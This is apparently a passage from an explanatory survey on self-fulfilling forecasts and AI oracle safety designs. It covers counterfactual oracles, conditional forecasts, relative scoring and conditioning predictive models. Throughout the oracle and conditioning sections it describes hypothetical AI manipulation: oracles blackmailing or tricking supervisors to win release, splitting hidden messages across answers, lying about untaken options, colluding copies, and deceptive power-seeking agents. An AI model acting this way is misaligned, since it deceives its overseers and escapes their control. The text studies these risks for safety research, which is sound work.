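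Most other projects also use past events, largely for convenience. *OpenForecaster* explains that developers training on future events would have to wait weeks for any useful signal. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic trained an open model on about 10,000 resolved questions. This raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let their model search the web during training, but they used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and added filters to keep out anything published after the forecast date. Their model scored 0.254, about level with Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256.

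A system that learns from events as they happen lacks this protection. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one that runs on a daily cycle. At eight each evening, it collects 500 questions that should have answers within a day, such as whether Dallas will reach 84–85°F. The model searches the web at least once for each question and gives four separate probabilities. The following evening, the system looks up the results, discards the roughly one-third of questions that still have no answer, and trains the model on the rest. Over eight days, three small models generally became more accurate.

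The forecasts in that system still could hardly affect the events they predicted. The program stored them without publishing them, and the model's only action in the outside world was to send queries to a search engine. Even a published forecast would not have changed the weather in Dallas. But some other popular questions are about things a person can control. For example, Turtel and colleagues asked their model whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times at a press appearance. That was largely up to Trump, who could have heard a published forecast.

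If developers did publish the forecasts, what the model learned would depend on a detail of the training. Suppose the event has a true chance of q, possibly because of what the model announced. With the squared-error reward, an answer of p then earns on average

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The last part measures how unpredictable the event is. If an announcement moves q from 0.5 to 0.9, that part shrinks from 0.25 to 0.09, so an answer at any given distance from q scores 0.16 better. But when a method compares four answers to the same question, as FutureWorld's does, all four get the same benefit and it cancels out. This resembles context swapping, in that an answer that makes the event more predictable helps the other answers just as much. If the developers announced only one of the four answers, though, that answer could still gain by moving q towards its own figure.

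Other methods would not cancel the benefit. The method that performed best for Turtel and colleagues compares each answer's score with a learned estimate of the expected score. This is harmless on questions that have already been resolved. In live training, however, an answer that made its event more predictable would tend to score above the estimate, and training would make such answers more common.

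Selection between whole models could have the same effect. If a company gave different clients different versions of its forecaster and kept copying the most accurate one, a version whose clients tended to do what it predicted would have an advantage. Competition between forecasting companies might work in a similar way, though much more slowly, if customers move to the company with the best record.

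A forecaster scored on accuracy gains when events become more predictable. Trading adds an incentive to bring about a particular outcome, because a trader profits if the event they bet on happens, and profits most if it was unlikely. If a ticket that pays $1 costs 5 cents, $500 buys 10,000 tickets, which pay $10,000 if the event happens. Anyone who could cause the event would have good reason to buy tickets before doing so.

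Language models already trade with real money. In early 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade for 57 days on the betting exchange Kalshi, and later also on Polymarket (*Prediction Arena*, 2026). All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi. The researchers limited each model to 15% of its account in any one market and considered the bets too small to move prices materially. They also did not train the models on the results. Larger operations may follow. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the founder of one start-up says its AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

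A predictor's forecasts can also return to it as input through market prices. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the leading forecasting systems in its comparison all use the market price as an input when a question has one. Once many such systems also trade, each will receive a price that partly reflects its own forecasts and those of the others. Their forecasts could then agree for reasons that have little to do with the event.

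No published study seems to have found a language-model forecaster steering the events that determine its score. This is only mildly reassuring, because none of the training projects described here tested for such steering, and nearly all of them used events the model could not have affected.

### Forecasts and bets that have changed events

People have influenced events through forecasts and prediction markets without AI. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* collects cases up to 2020 and notes that some are speculative. The best-supported case concerns the 2016 US presidential election, which most forecasters expected Hillary Clinton to win. Days before the vote, the FBI's director, James Comey, wrote to Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that expecting Clinton to win had been a factor in sending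 the letter. Confident forecasts may also have kept some of Clinton's supporters at home, but this is harder to establish.

In the summer of 2014, one forecast projected that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015. The real number was far lower, partly, it seems, because the forecast helped prompt the international response. The forecast scores terribly against the outcome, but the outcome never tested it, because it had assumed that nobody would do anything more to stop the disease. As with the hospital's treatments, it would have been better to ask for one forecast with a response and another without. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the things AI forecasters haven't yet mastered.

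Some people have tried to profit by planting false information. In July 2017, an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a possibly invented poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan, by 30% to 26%. Its website had gone online the same month, and messages from a chat room for users of the political betting site PredictIt suggested that one of them was behind it. The poll lowered the price of a ticket on Stabenow's re-election from 78 cents to as low as 63 the next day. It may also have encouraged Kid Rock, who shared it and soon afterwards promised to take a "hard look" at running. The political scientist Michael McDonald thought that the hoaxers wanted attention more than money, and Delphi Analytica denied that it existed to move markets.

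Forecasters can also manipulate a contest in which their own forecasts determine the score. Replication Markets, a project that asked people to predict which scientific findings would hold up, paid some prizes before anyone had repeated the studies, using an estimate calculated from the participants' answers. In one round the organisers discovered a coordinated "attack" that accounted for about a third of the answers. They said it would have changed some forecasts and prizes, though less than they had feared. An AI forecaster would have a similar weakness if its developers trained it to match market prices or other models' forecasts rather than wait for real results.

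A forecaster whom everyone trusts can make one prediction come true and another fail. Suppose a celebrated investor buys shares in a company at $30. Others copy the purchase and the price rises to $33, so the investor's judgment looks sound before the company has earned anything more. Now suppose a private-equity fund, which buys stakes in companies that aren't on the stock market, has enough money for three projects of equal size. They will return 20%, 12% and 4%, an average of 12%. The investor warns that private equity will disappoint, a third of the money leaves, and the fund drops its worst project, which raises its average return to 16%.

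The warning now looks mistaken, though it may have been right about the fund as it stood then. People who trust the investor less as a result are learning the wrong lesson, and a model retrained on the same record would learn it too. Its next, more optimistic forecast could bring the money back and lower the average again. In a real market, many other things affect returns, and traders who had seen the pattern several times would probably start to allow for it. To find out how good such a forecaster is, someone would have to record its forecasts without announcing them, or ask only about things its forecasts can't affect, such as tomorrow's weather.

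## Oracle designs meant to remove the reason to manipulate

A forecast is useful only if someone hears it, but then it can affect events. AI safety researchers have looked for ways to use the answers of a powerful oracle, an AI system restricted to answering questions, without giving it a reason to shape events through them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even in this narrow role.

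### Influence through answers alone

An oracle is usually pictured as a computer sealed in a "box", with a single channel for its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the box is perfect. Even then, the oracle can affect the world through what people do after reading its answers. It might trick, bribe or blackmail the person asking the questions, or give answers that change events in small ways until somebody releases it.

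There is little evidence that people would fall for such manipulation. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the oracle persuaded the supervisor to release it surprisingly often. They prefer to assume the worst, so in their model at least one possible answer would get the oracle released, and release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises its reward will then give that answer, whatever the question.

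An oracle can also change events without manipulating anyone. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a defender can guess which of two equally likely situations holds, or decline to guess. A wrong guess is penalized so heavily that the defender declines, and the attacker's best reply leaves the defender with a payoff of 3. If an oracle privately tells the defender the truth, the attacker, who knows about the oracle, expects a correct guess and switches to a move that leaves the defender with only 2. No way of scoring the oracle's answers would prevent this, so the designs below deal only with an oracle's reasons for choosing one answer over another.

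### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main proposal is the counterfactual oracle, which works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question whose answer a machine can check later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle answers, and then a random draw decides what happens to the answer.
3. Usually, perhaps 99 times in 100, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
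4. In the remaining cases, called erasures, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the real outcome, and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.

Let F be the quantity in question, o the answer, E an erasure and S the scoring rule, for example −(F − o)². The oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E].

Proper scoring rules stop working when a forecast can influence the outcome. But in an erasure nobody has seen o, so F can't depend on it, and the best answer is the honest one, o = E[F | E], which is the value to expect if nobody reads the answer. An answer designed to win the oracle's release could work only if someone read it, but the reward is then already fixed at zero, and in an erasure the same answer would score badly as a forecast.

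The design also determines which forecast to give when several could come true. In the newspaper example, a forecast of a bank run would be accurate at 10%, 60% or 90%. A counterfactual oracle would report the chance of a run if the newspaper published nothing. If that chance were 20%, it would answer 20%, and neither the scoring rule nor any goal the oracle had could make 90% a better answer. Publishing the 20% forecast would make it wrong, though, because under the formula used for that example, it would lower the chance of a run to about 16%.

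Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this gap with 26 fictional companies, whose profits range from 0 to 25 when nobody sees a forecast. When people see one, a company makes 70% of what it would have made otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6, with a published forecast of 6, makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from erasures. Its error fell to zero on hidden answers but stayed high on published ones. If every forecast exactly matches the profit the company would make with the forecast hidden, the average squared error on published forecasts is about 19, or a typical miss of more than 4.

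A forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate once published, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and retraining on published results would have led the network to that forecast. The experiment therefore shows which question a counterfactual oracle answers. It doesn't test whether the design prevents manipulation, because a network this simple, trained by ordinary fitting, couldn't have learned to manipulate.

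*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes the design in familiar machine-learning terms, as a system that keeps learning while in use, but only from cases picked at random. The researcher Paul Christiano had already made a similar proposal, "counterfactual oversight", in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on the website Arbital. In his proposal, people label a random sample of cases and pick the sample only after the system has handled them, so any case might be one they label.

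### Where hidden answers stop working

The automatic system must be able to check the outcome without help from anyone who has read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answers people read will be informative only if somebody gives patients the treatment and records the result whenever an answer is erased.

Scoring only the erased answers also slows learning. With one erasure in every hundred questions, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. Asking many questions at once helps, because a single erasure can then cover all of them and the oracle receives the sum of the scores.

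After an erasure the users still have no answer, so they would naturally ask a second oracle, which undoes the design. Suppose they always do so and publish its answer. If the second oracle forecasts 6 for the company above, the company makes 7.8, so the first oracle's best hidden answer was 7.8. If the second oracle has the same design and expects a replacement of its own, its best answer rises too. A long enough chain of such oracles ends at 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the erasures were supposed to rule out.

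Separate organisations could cause the same problem by accident. If five investment firms each run a counterfactual oracle on the same companies and hide answers on different days, each firm's hidden answers will be scored in a market that is reacting to the other four firms' oracles.

Answers that people read can also change later questions. A frightening forecast might push companies into cautious, steady business, making next year's profits easier to predict even if nobody reads that year's forecast. The oracle gains nothing from this if it aims only to do well on the current question, which Armstrong and O'Rourke make a condition of the design. But rewarding an oracle for one question at a time doesn't guarantee that training will give it such a narrow aim. Developers who kept copying their most accurate oracles could also inadvertently select for this kind of influence, much as population-based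 training did.

Even when a counterfactual oracle works as intended, its answer describes a world in which nobody received that answer. That is fine for tomorrow's weather. For an epidemic, the answer is the number of people who would fall ill if the oracle had warned nobody. A health ministry might find that number alarming enough to act, but couldn't tell from it which action would help. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, later fitted a counterfactual oracle into a wider family of designs that plan in a deliberately altered model of the world.

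### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits what the answers can be. The oracle chooses from a list of answers that its designers believe are safe, which can be as short as "yes" and "no". For example, it might be given a list of shares and asked to pick one that will do well over the next week. Its reward is 1 if that share performs best and 0 if it performs worst, with evenly spaced rewards for the ranks in between.

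The reward has to depend on one answer at a time. An oracle that also gained from later answers could spread a dangerous message over many of them, each harmless alone. Two oracles could do this together. Suppose the designers think five binary digits are too few to do harm, but they need ten to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. If they ask one oracle for the first five digits and another for the last five, and can check the answer only when they have all ten, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both released. To prevent this, the designers would have to check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

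A short answer can still bring about what it predicts. If an oracle is asked whether a bank will fail, answering "yes" could start a run that makes it fail. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers.

Another proposal would let users ask an oracle questions whose answers no formula can score. If the oracle picks a research project to fund, its users could fund another at random and reward the oracle according to how much better they think its choice turned out. They wouldn't have to define in advance what makes a project good. But the oracle would gain by picking whatever impresses the users, which is also a weakness of training on human feedback.

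### A forecast for each possible response

A health ministry could instead ask for a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each possible response, like the forecasts with and without treatment in the medical examples. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that conditioning on the response can give a right answer to a question that otherwise has none.

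In a stylised epidemic, policy makers introduce social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the infections, and without it they always happen. A forecast of 80% therefore leads to distancing and few infections, while a forecast of 30% leads to no distancing and many infections. Any unconditional forecast from 0 to 100% is wrong, but the conditional forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is right. On hearing it, the policy makers choose distancing, and few infections follow.

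The conditional forecast works because it affects infections only by changing what the policy makers do. Boeken and colleagues call this condition forecast-invariance. If Y is the outcome, A the response and F the forecast, it requires

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where do(F) means that somebody issues the forecast F. Once the response is known, the forecast makes no further difference. They also prove that this is the right condition to look for when one knows only which things influence which. A correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist only if the response blocks every connection between the forecast and the outcome.

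People's private reactions can violate the condition. Residents who read "many infections without distancing" may stay at home even if the government does nothing, which would prevent the predicted infections. The forecaster could fix this by adding the residents' behaviour to the list of responses.

Hidden information is harder to deal with. Suppose the policy makers also see hospital reports that the forecaster doesn't. If they introduce distancing after a mild forecast, the reports were probably bad, but after an alarming forecast they might introduce it even if the reports were ordinary. The expected number of infections after distancing therefore depends on the preceding forecast. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

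A list of responses can also be too coarse. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a professor who asks how lunch would be at each nearby restaurant without specifying a dish. A forecast of a disappointing lunch at one restaurant might lead the professor to order something cheap there, making the forecast true. Listing every dish would remove most of this influence, but the list could become enormous.

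### Lying about the option nobody takes

Conditional forecasts also give the forecaster a new way to manipulate, which the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm described in 2010. Their example has two options, which could be a novel with a 50% chance of making a profit and a cookbook with a 25% chance. The publisher can afford only one and will choose the book with the better forecast. The forecaster receives a logarithmic score on its forecast for the published book.

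| Forecast for the novel | Forecast for the cookbook | Book published | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | Novel | 0.693 |
| 20% | 25% | Cookbook | 0.562 |

The forecaster does better by understating the novel's chances, because the cookbook's likely failure is easier to predict. Nobody finds out that the 20% was wrong, because the novel is never published. The forecast for the cookbook is accurate, so the publisher could check the forecaster's record for years and find nothing wrong.

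Othman and Sandholm proved that a single forecaster will always have opportunities to manipulate if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Boeken and colleagues add that an ordinary scoring rule can even reward a false forecast about the option taken if decision makers may respond to forecasts in any way.

One remedy is to leave the decision partly to chance. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, study markets in which experts predict the effects of several possible actions and a decision maker then chooses one. Their solution gives every action some chance of being chosen and divides the score by that chance. If the publisher takes the novel with probability r, and the two forecasts would earn S_novel and S_cookbook, the expected score is

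r × S_novel/r + (1 − r) × S_cookbook/(1 − r) = S_novel + S_cookbook.

The probability r has cancelled out, so the forecaster can't gain by changing it. But this requires the publisher to sometimes bring out the worse book, and it would require a health ministry to sometimes let an epidemic spread. Hudson doubts that people could commit to very bad actions, or that they know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Making the bad actions very rare doesn't solve the problem for machine learning, because a model then needs a huge amount of data to learn about them.

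The publisher could instead reward the forecaster according to how the book does. The forecaster would then benefit from the publisher choosing the better book, but its forecasts could be inaccurate as long as they led to that choice. Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose a profitable book earns the forecaster 1 point and an accurate forecast earns up to 0.2 more. Steering the publisher to the cookbook loses the forecaster 0.25 points on average, more than the whole bonus, so the forecaster gains by being honest about the chosen book.

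This works only if the designers can say how much each outcome is worth, which is the same difficulty Russell sees in fixed objectives. Hudson points out that it can also fail when the outcome changes what the decision maker values. A forecaster whose pay depends on the client's satisfaction could gain by steering the client toward an outcome that makes them easier to satisfy.

Boeken and colleagues also propose a score that needs no such values. It compares the forecast with how often the event happened in repeated cases, and corrects for chance variation. The result estimates the forecaster's regret, so steering people towards predictable options neither improves nor worsens the score. A forecaster could therefore still lie about the novel without being penalised. The method also needs at least two outcomes for each response under the same forecast, which are easy to get for daily traffic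 on a road but not for a single epidemic.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson lets the publisher go on choosing the book with the best forecast, but asks for forecasts from two or more forecasters. Each one receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

S_i = s(p_i, q) − [1/(n − 1)] × Σ_{j≠i} s(p_j, q).

Here n is the number of forecasters, s is an ordinary proper scoring rule, p_i is forecaster i's forecast for the action taken, and q is the true probabilities. The scores add up to zero, so one forecaster can gain only what others lose.

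Suppose the publisher asks both Ada and Ben about each book and believes whoever is more hopeful about it. The table shows what happens when both give the same false forecast and Ada then switches to the truth. Both give true forecasts for any book not mentioned.

| Ada's forecast | Ben's forecast | Book published | Ada's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel 20% | Novel 20% | Cookbook | 0 |
| Novel 50% | Novel 20% | Novel | +0.223 |
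| Cookbook 60% | Cookbook 60% | Cookbook | 0 |
| Cookbook 25% | Cookbook 60% | Cookbook | +0.253 |

When both forecasters understate the novel's chances, the publisher chooses the more predictable cookbook. Both benefit equally, so the benefit disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. If Ada instead tells the truth about the novel, the publisher believes her and publishes the novel, and she outscores Ben. When both exaggerate the cookbook's chances, Ada can tell the truth without changing the decision, because the publisher still believes Ben, and she again outscores him.

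Hudson's main theorem assumes that there are at least two forecasters, that they all know the true probabilities, and that each tries to maximise its own relative score given what the others report. It also assumes that the decision maker can rank any two sets of probabilities and always believes the most favourable forecast. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster could raise its relative score by changing its own report. Under these assumptions, in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action they would have chosen if they had known the true probabilities, and every forecast about that action is correct.

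Forecasts about the other actions may still be false, because forecasters earn nothing extra for getting them right. Hudson shows that there are limits to how false they can be. If Ben's forecast for a rejected book is wildly wrong, Ada may be able to get that book published and profit from his mistake. A decision maker willing to choose at random among several acceptable actions can get honest forecasts for all of them without having to risk a terrible action.

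Averaging the forecasts also works with two forecasters if the decision maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. With three or more, one honest forecaster may not be able to move the average far enough to change the decision.

Long lists of options are manageable too. The publisher can divide 1,024 manuscripts into halves, ask what to expect if the final choice comes from each half, keep the better half and repeat, which takes ten comparisons. Even quicker, the publisher can ask another forecaster which manuscript will win, then compare that one with all the rest as a group.

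Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that offers this guarantee and is symmetric across actions, outcomes and forecasters must be zero-sum. Honest conditional forecasts are therefore unlikely unless someone deliberately builds in competition between forecasters.

The experiments used an artificial world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker with random preferences tended to choose actions whose predicted outcomes it preferred. Hudson deliberately included the influence term in training so that models would learn to sway the decision if doing so improved their score.

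Models that Hudson scored individually became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With relative scoring, both accuracy across all the actions and the decision maker's results kept improving.

Relative scoring also repaired models that had already learned to manipulate. The most effective version randomly switched off parts of a single model to produce two slightly different forecasts, then scored them against each other. It removed the manipulation faster and more completely than training without the influence term. When the two forecasts were identical, relative scoring had almost the same effect as leaving that term out. Ordinary gradient training already leaves it out, so relative scoring would matter most for forecasters that search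 for a high score, or where developers select between models.

The assumption that all forecasters know the same things is important, because a better-informed forecaster can gain by steering decisions towards subjects its rival knows little about. Suppose Ada and Ben both know that the novel has a 50% chance, but only Ada has learned that the cookbook's chance is 40%, while Ben thinks it is 10%. If both are honest, the publisher chooses the novel and they tie. If Ada claims 51% for the cookbook, the publisher chooses it, and she beats Ben by 0.287 nats on average, because his forecast is further from the truth than hers. Hudson is less concerned about this problem when both forecasts come from the same model, and the experiment with two slightly different forecasts found no sign of it.

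But using one model for both forecasts also makes it less safe to assume, as the theorem does, that each forecaster is trying to outscore the other. If the model has an aim besides scoring well, two copies could give the same dishonest forecast, and each would score zero, as if both had been honest. Either copy could score higher by being honest while the other was not, but copies of the same model are likely to give the same answer to the same question.

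## Getting useful work from a predictor by conditioning it

A pretrained language model continues text rather than answering questions as an oracle does, so to get useful work from it, a person has to write an opening whose likely continuation would be useful. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how far people could safely take this approach, called conditioning, with very capable models. Its standard example is to have a model predict AI safety research that nobody has done yet, and then use the research. Hubinger and colleagues consider conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from such a model, though most of the paper is about how it could go wrong.

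### Prompts as observations

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training data. People write, some of their writing reaches the internet, and a program collects it, filters it and splits it into tokens. To predict that data well, a model needs some picture of the world behind the text and of the collection process.

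The model treats a prompt as evidence, as if the text had appeared in its data. It infers what kind of world would probably have produced that text, then predicts what comes next. It can also infer earlier facts from later events. For example, if somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is probably there today. These inferences depend on what the model has learned. If a prompt reports that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information might infer that he moved home to family, while a model that has learned he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake.

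A prompt can establish only that certain words appeared, and those words may be false. Hubinger and colleagues call conditioning on such text an observation conditional. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The attribution to ARC changed the kind of document the model was predicting, but it couldn't make the announced solution a real one.

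The proposal also assumes that the model chooses each output only to be the best prediction at that point, and never to make later predictions easier, which pretraining doesn't reward. If so, a pure predictor would never try to take over the world's computers to improve its forecasts, though it might write out a plan to do so if it were predicting an agent that had one.

### Choosing plans by how they will look

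The difference between the camera and the world matters most when somebody uses a predictor to choose actions. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives a toy case in which a predictor could show people a future that looks good but is bad. A vault contains a diamond, a camera and automatic defences. As *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* summarises it, a predictor takes the video so far and a plan for the vault's machinery, and forecasts the later video. A separate planner searches for plans for which the forecast video still shows a diamond.

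Suppose the planner is comparing three plans, with these invented chances:

| Plan | Diamond is still in the vault | Video shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Sound the alarm | 70% | 70% |
| Lock the inner door | 90% | 90% |
| Let a thief in who will put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera | 0% | 99% |

The planner picks the thief, and the predictor has made no mistake, since the video will almost certainly show a diamond. People wanted to keep the diamond but told the planner to make the video show one, so the objective is misspecified in Russell's sense. A more accurate predictor wouldn't help, because it would only be better at identifying the tricks that work.

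The danger grows with the number of plans the planner considers. If one plan in a million would fool the camera, a person who thinks of 20 plans has a 1 in 50,000 chance of including one. A program that searches ten million plans will find about ten of them and rank them at the top. Rubi Hudson's *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024) describes a safer division of labour, in which a person thinks of the plans and judges the outcomes, and the model only forecasts what each plan would lead to.

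ARC would like to train the predictor to report what it has worked out about events off screen, such as tampering with the camera. But people would have to grade the reports, and they can reward only explanations that seem true to them. Hubinger and colleagues assume this problem is unsolved. They agree that it makes planning with a predictor unsafe, and mostly propose having the model predict what capable people would write. However, they also consider a form of planning in which a model tries out many arguments to find those most likely to persuade people to slow AI development. This search selects for persuasiveness whether or not the arguments are sound, and they warn that it could help people argue convincingly for something false.

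### When the likeliest author is an unsafe AI

The main danger comes from asking for unusually good work. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 the most likely player was a computer. A model given the opening of a brilliant research paper has to infer in a similar way whether its author is a human or an AI.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how fast the inference can shift. Suppose the model expects 1 in 1,000 authors to be an unsafe AI, which writes a successful paper half the time, while human authors succeed once in 10,000 tries. If the prompt implies that the paper is a success, the probability that the AI wrote it is

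(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.83.

The table changes only the human success rate.

| How often humans succeed | Chance that the author of a successful paper is the AI |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% |

The possibility that an AI wrote the text hardly matters for ordinary requests, but an AI becomes the most likely author for the most valuable ones. An unsafe AI might publish a "solution" that manipulates its readers, and the model would then be predicting what that AI would write. This could be harmful even if the model isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a human researcher doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence, either. The risk also doesn't require training data from such an AI, as long as the model gives some probability to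 one existing.

They saw a mild version of this inference in GPT-3.5. The model wrote a bland article about the future of AI, and when they asked at the end who the author was, it answered "an AI writer". When they asked at the start of the article, it gave the name Sophia. This is weak evidence, because the model had already had some assistant training, which may have made it more likely to mention AI.

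An accurate model will predict unsafe authors mainly when unsafe AI really is likely, so the method would work only in a world that was already fairly safe. To reduce the risk, users would have to describe a world safer than the real one.

### The cost of keeping the author human

One way to do this is to supply evidence that the world has little AI. The prompt could include news reports that a disaster has destroyed computer chip factories, or that a nuclear war has set back civilisation but left some safety researchers at work. If such reports cut the share of unsafe AI authors to 1 in 100,000, the 83% above would fall to about 5%.

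But an AI that already existed in secret could have faked the news. Suppose the model gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that such an AI exists and would fake whatever the prompt reports, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of real news of the disaster. If researchers still succeed only once in 10,000 tries after the disaster, the chance of real news followed by human success is 1 in 10 million, so the hidden AI is 100 times as likely. If the disaster instead gives the researchers decades of extra time, and they succeed once in 10 tries, real news followed by human success is ten times as likely as the hidden AI. An unlikely event in the prompt therefore helps only if it makes human success much more likely. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a real AI wouldn't know exactly what to fake, which would make the problem less severe.

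They also consider other remedies, each with a price.

| Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Ask about a time before powerful AI | The model must do without recent data, or else it has learned that the past went differently and may treat the prompt as fiction |
| Describe a world whose AIs are safe | Users need to know of a safe design, and could then consider building it |
| Ask the model what to put in the prompt | Users still have to trust whoever the model predicts as the author of that advice |
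| Split the work into many short projects | Some research needs years of continuous work |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | The filter must miss almost nothing, and an AI could get people to write for it |
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | Goals such as "make AI safe" have no agreed formal statement, and people may still read the proof |
| Ask for less | Users give up any work that people could not have done |

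Short projects carry another risk because there are more of them. If each project has an independent 5% chance of an unsafe author, users should expect one such author in every 20 projects. They also can't safely combine the work by putting the result of one project into the prompt for the next. A year's worth of research that appears overnight is even less likely than the same research done over a year, so it is stronger evidence of an AI author.

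The most practical remedy is to ask for less. Hubinger and colleagues recommend making increasingly ambitious requests and stopping when the answers no longer improve. Asking for more than the model can do doesn't improve the answers, and it makes the model more likely to predict text written by an AI. They hope careful prompts can get the model to do anything a group of highly capable people could do in about five years under perfect conditions. They don't expect the method to work beyond that, and would use it to prepare safer methods for stronger models.

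The approach also depends on every user of the model being careful. Someone on the same team might ask about their future great-grandchildren, or about share prices in the year they plan to retire, and the model could answer by predicting a future full of unsafe AI.

Users who condition a predictor don't have to write down a goal for it, but they do have to specify the world its text comes from. The model fills in whatever they leave out with the details it predicts are most likely. As with Midas's wish, omissions can cause trouble, but here they affect whose work the model predicts rather than what a machine sacrifices to reach its goal.

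### When a model predicts itself

A model that generates text receives its own words as input, and it could treat them like any other text or recognise them as its own. Hubinger and colleagues think a strong model may find recognising generated text easier than generating it, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. For example, if a page claims to list the prime factors of an enormous number and the factors are wrong, the model may infer that a model wrote the page.

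When a model is predicting its own output, accuracy no longer determines what it should write, because whatever it writes is the correct prediction. It could continue an essay with a paragraph about whales or one about gardening and be right either way. Hubinger and colleagues would like the model to continue any text as if it had appeared on the internet, whoever wrote it. They don't know whether training will produce this behavior or self-prediction, but they expect companies to deal with the problem anyway, since a model that merely predicts itself is hardly any use.

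Companies have less reason to fix the related problem of self-fulfilling forecasts. A model's predictions never affected the old text it was trained on, so training neither rewarded nor penalised it for considering their effects. The model may have learned to consider them anyway, because human forecasters in that text sometimes do.

The prompt could imply that nobody will read the model's answer, as in the counterfactual oracle. But another AI might predict the answer, and people might act on that AI's prediction. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the prompt should probably describe a world without any powerful AI. Ruling out all powerful AI is a stronger requirement than ruling out unsafe AI, so the prompt has to be less likely, which again makes a hidden AI a more plausible explanation for the prompt.

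### Whether training produces such a predictor

All these problems arise even if the model is a predictor of what its camera would record. Hubinger and colleagues list nine things a capable language model might be, and rule out four of them for models that reach human level across many tasks.

| What the model might be | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| A loose collection of rules of thumb | Too weak, because predicting people takes some ability to optimise |
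| A model of which tokens follow which | Too weak, because what people write depends on the world around them |
| A simulator with a stock of human characters | Too weak for the same reason |
| An agent pursuing a stand-in for prediction, such as good grammar | Further training should remove the difference |
| An agent that minimises its training loss | Possible |
| An agent that maximises its accuracy over the long run | Possible, and it might make a bad prediction now to get easier ones later |
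| A deceptive agent that wants power | Possible, and it would predict well in training in order to survive it |
| A general inductor, which considers every possible source of its data | Possible |
| A predictor with a fixed idea of its physical camera | Possible, and the one they want |

Several of these could produce the same text for ordinary prompts, but they would differ on the strange prompts the proposal relies on.

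Hubinger and colleagues argue that a predictor is still easier to get from training than most other kinds of safe AI, because a model that already knows a great deal about the world needs very little extra information to have the goal of predicting the next token. Nearly all the difficulty of prediction lies in knowing the world. The goal of satisfying human preferences would need much more information, because preferences are complicated and the model must at least identify which part of its knowledge describes them.

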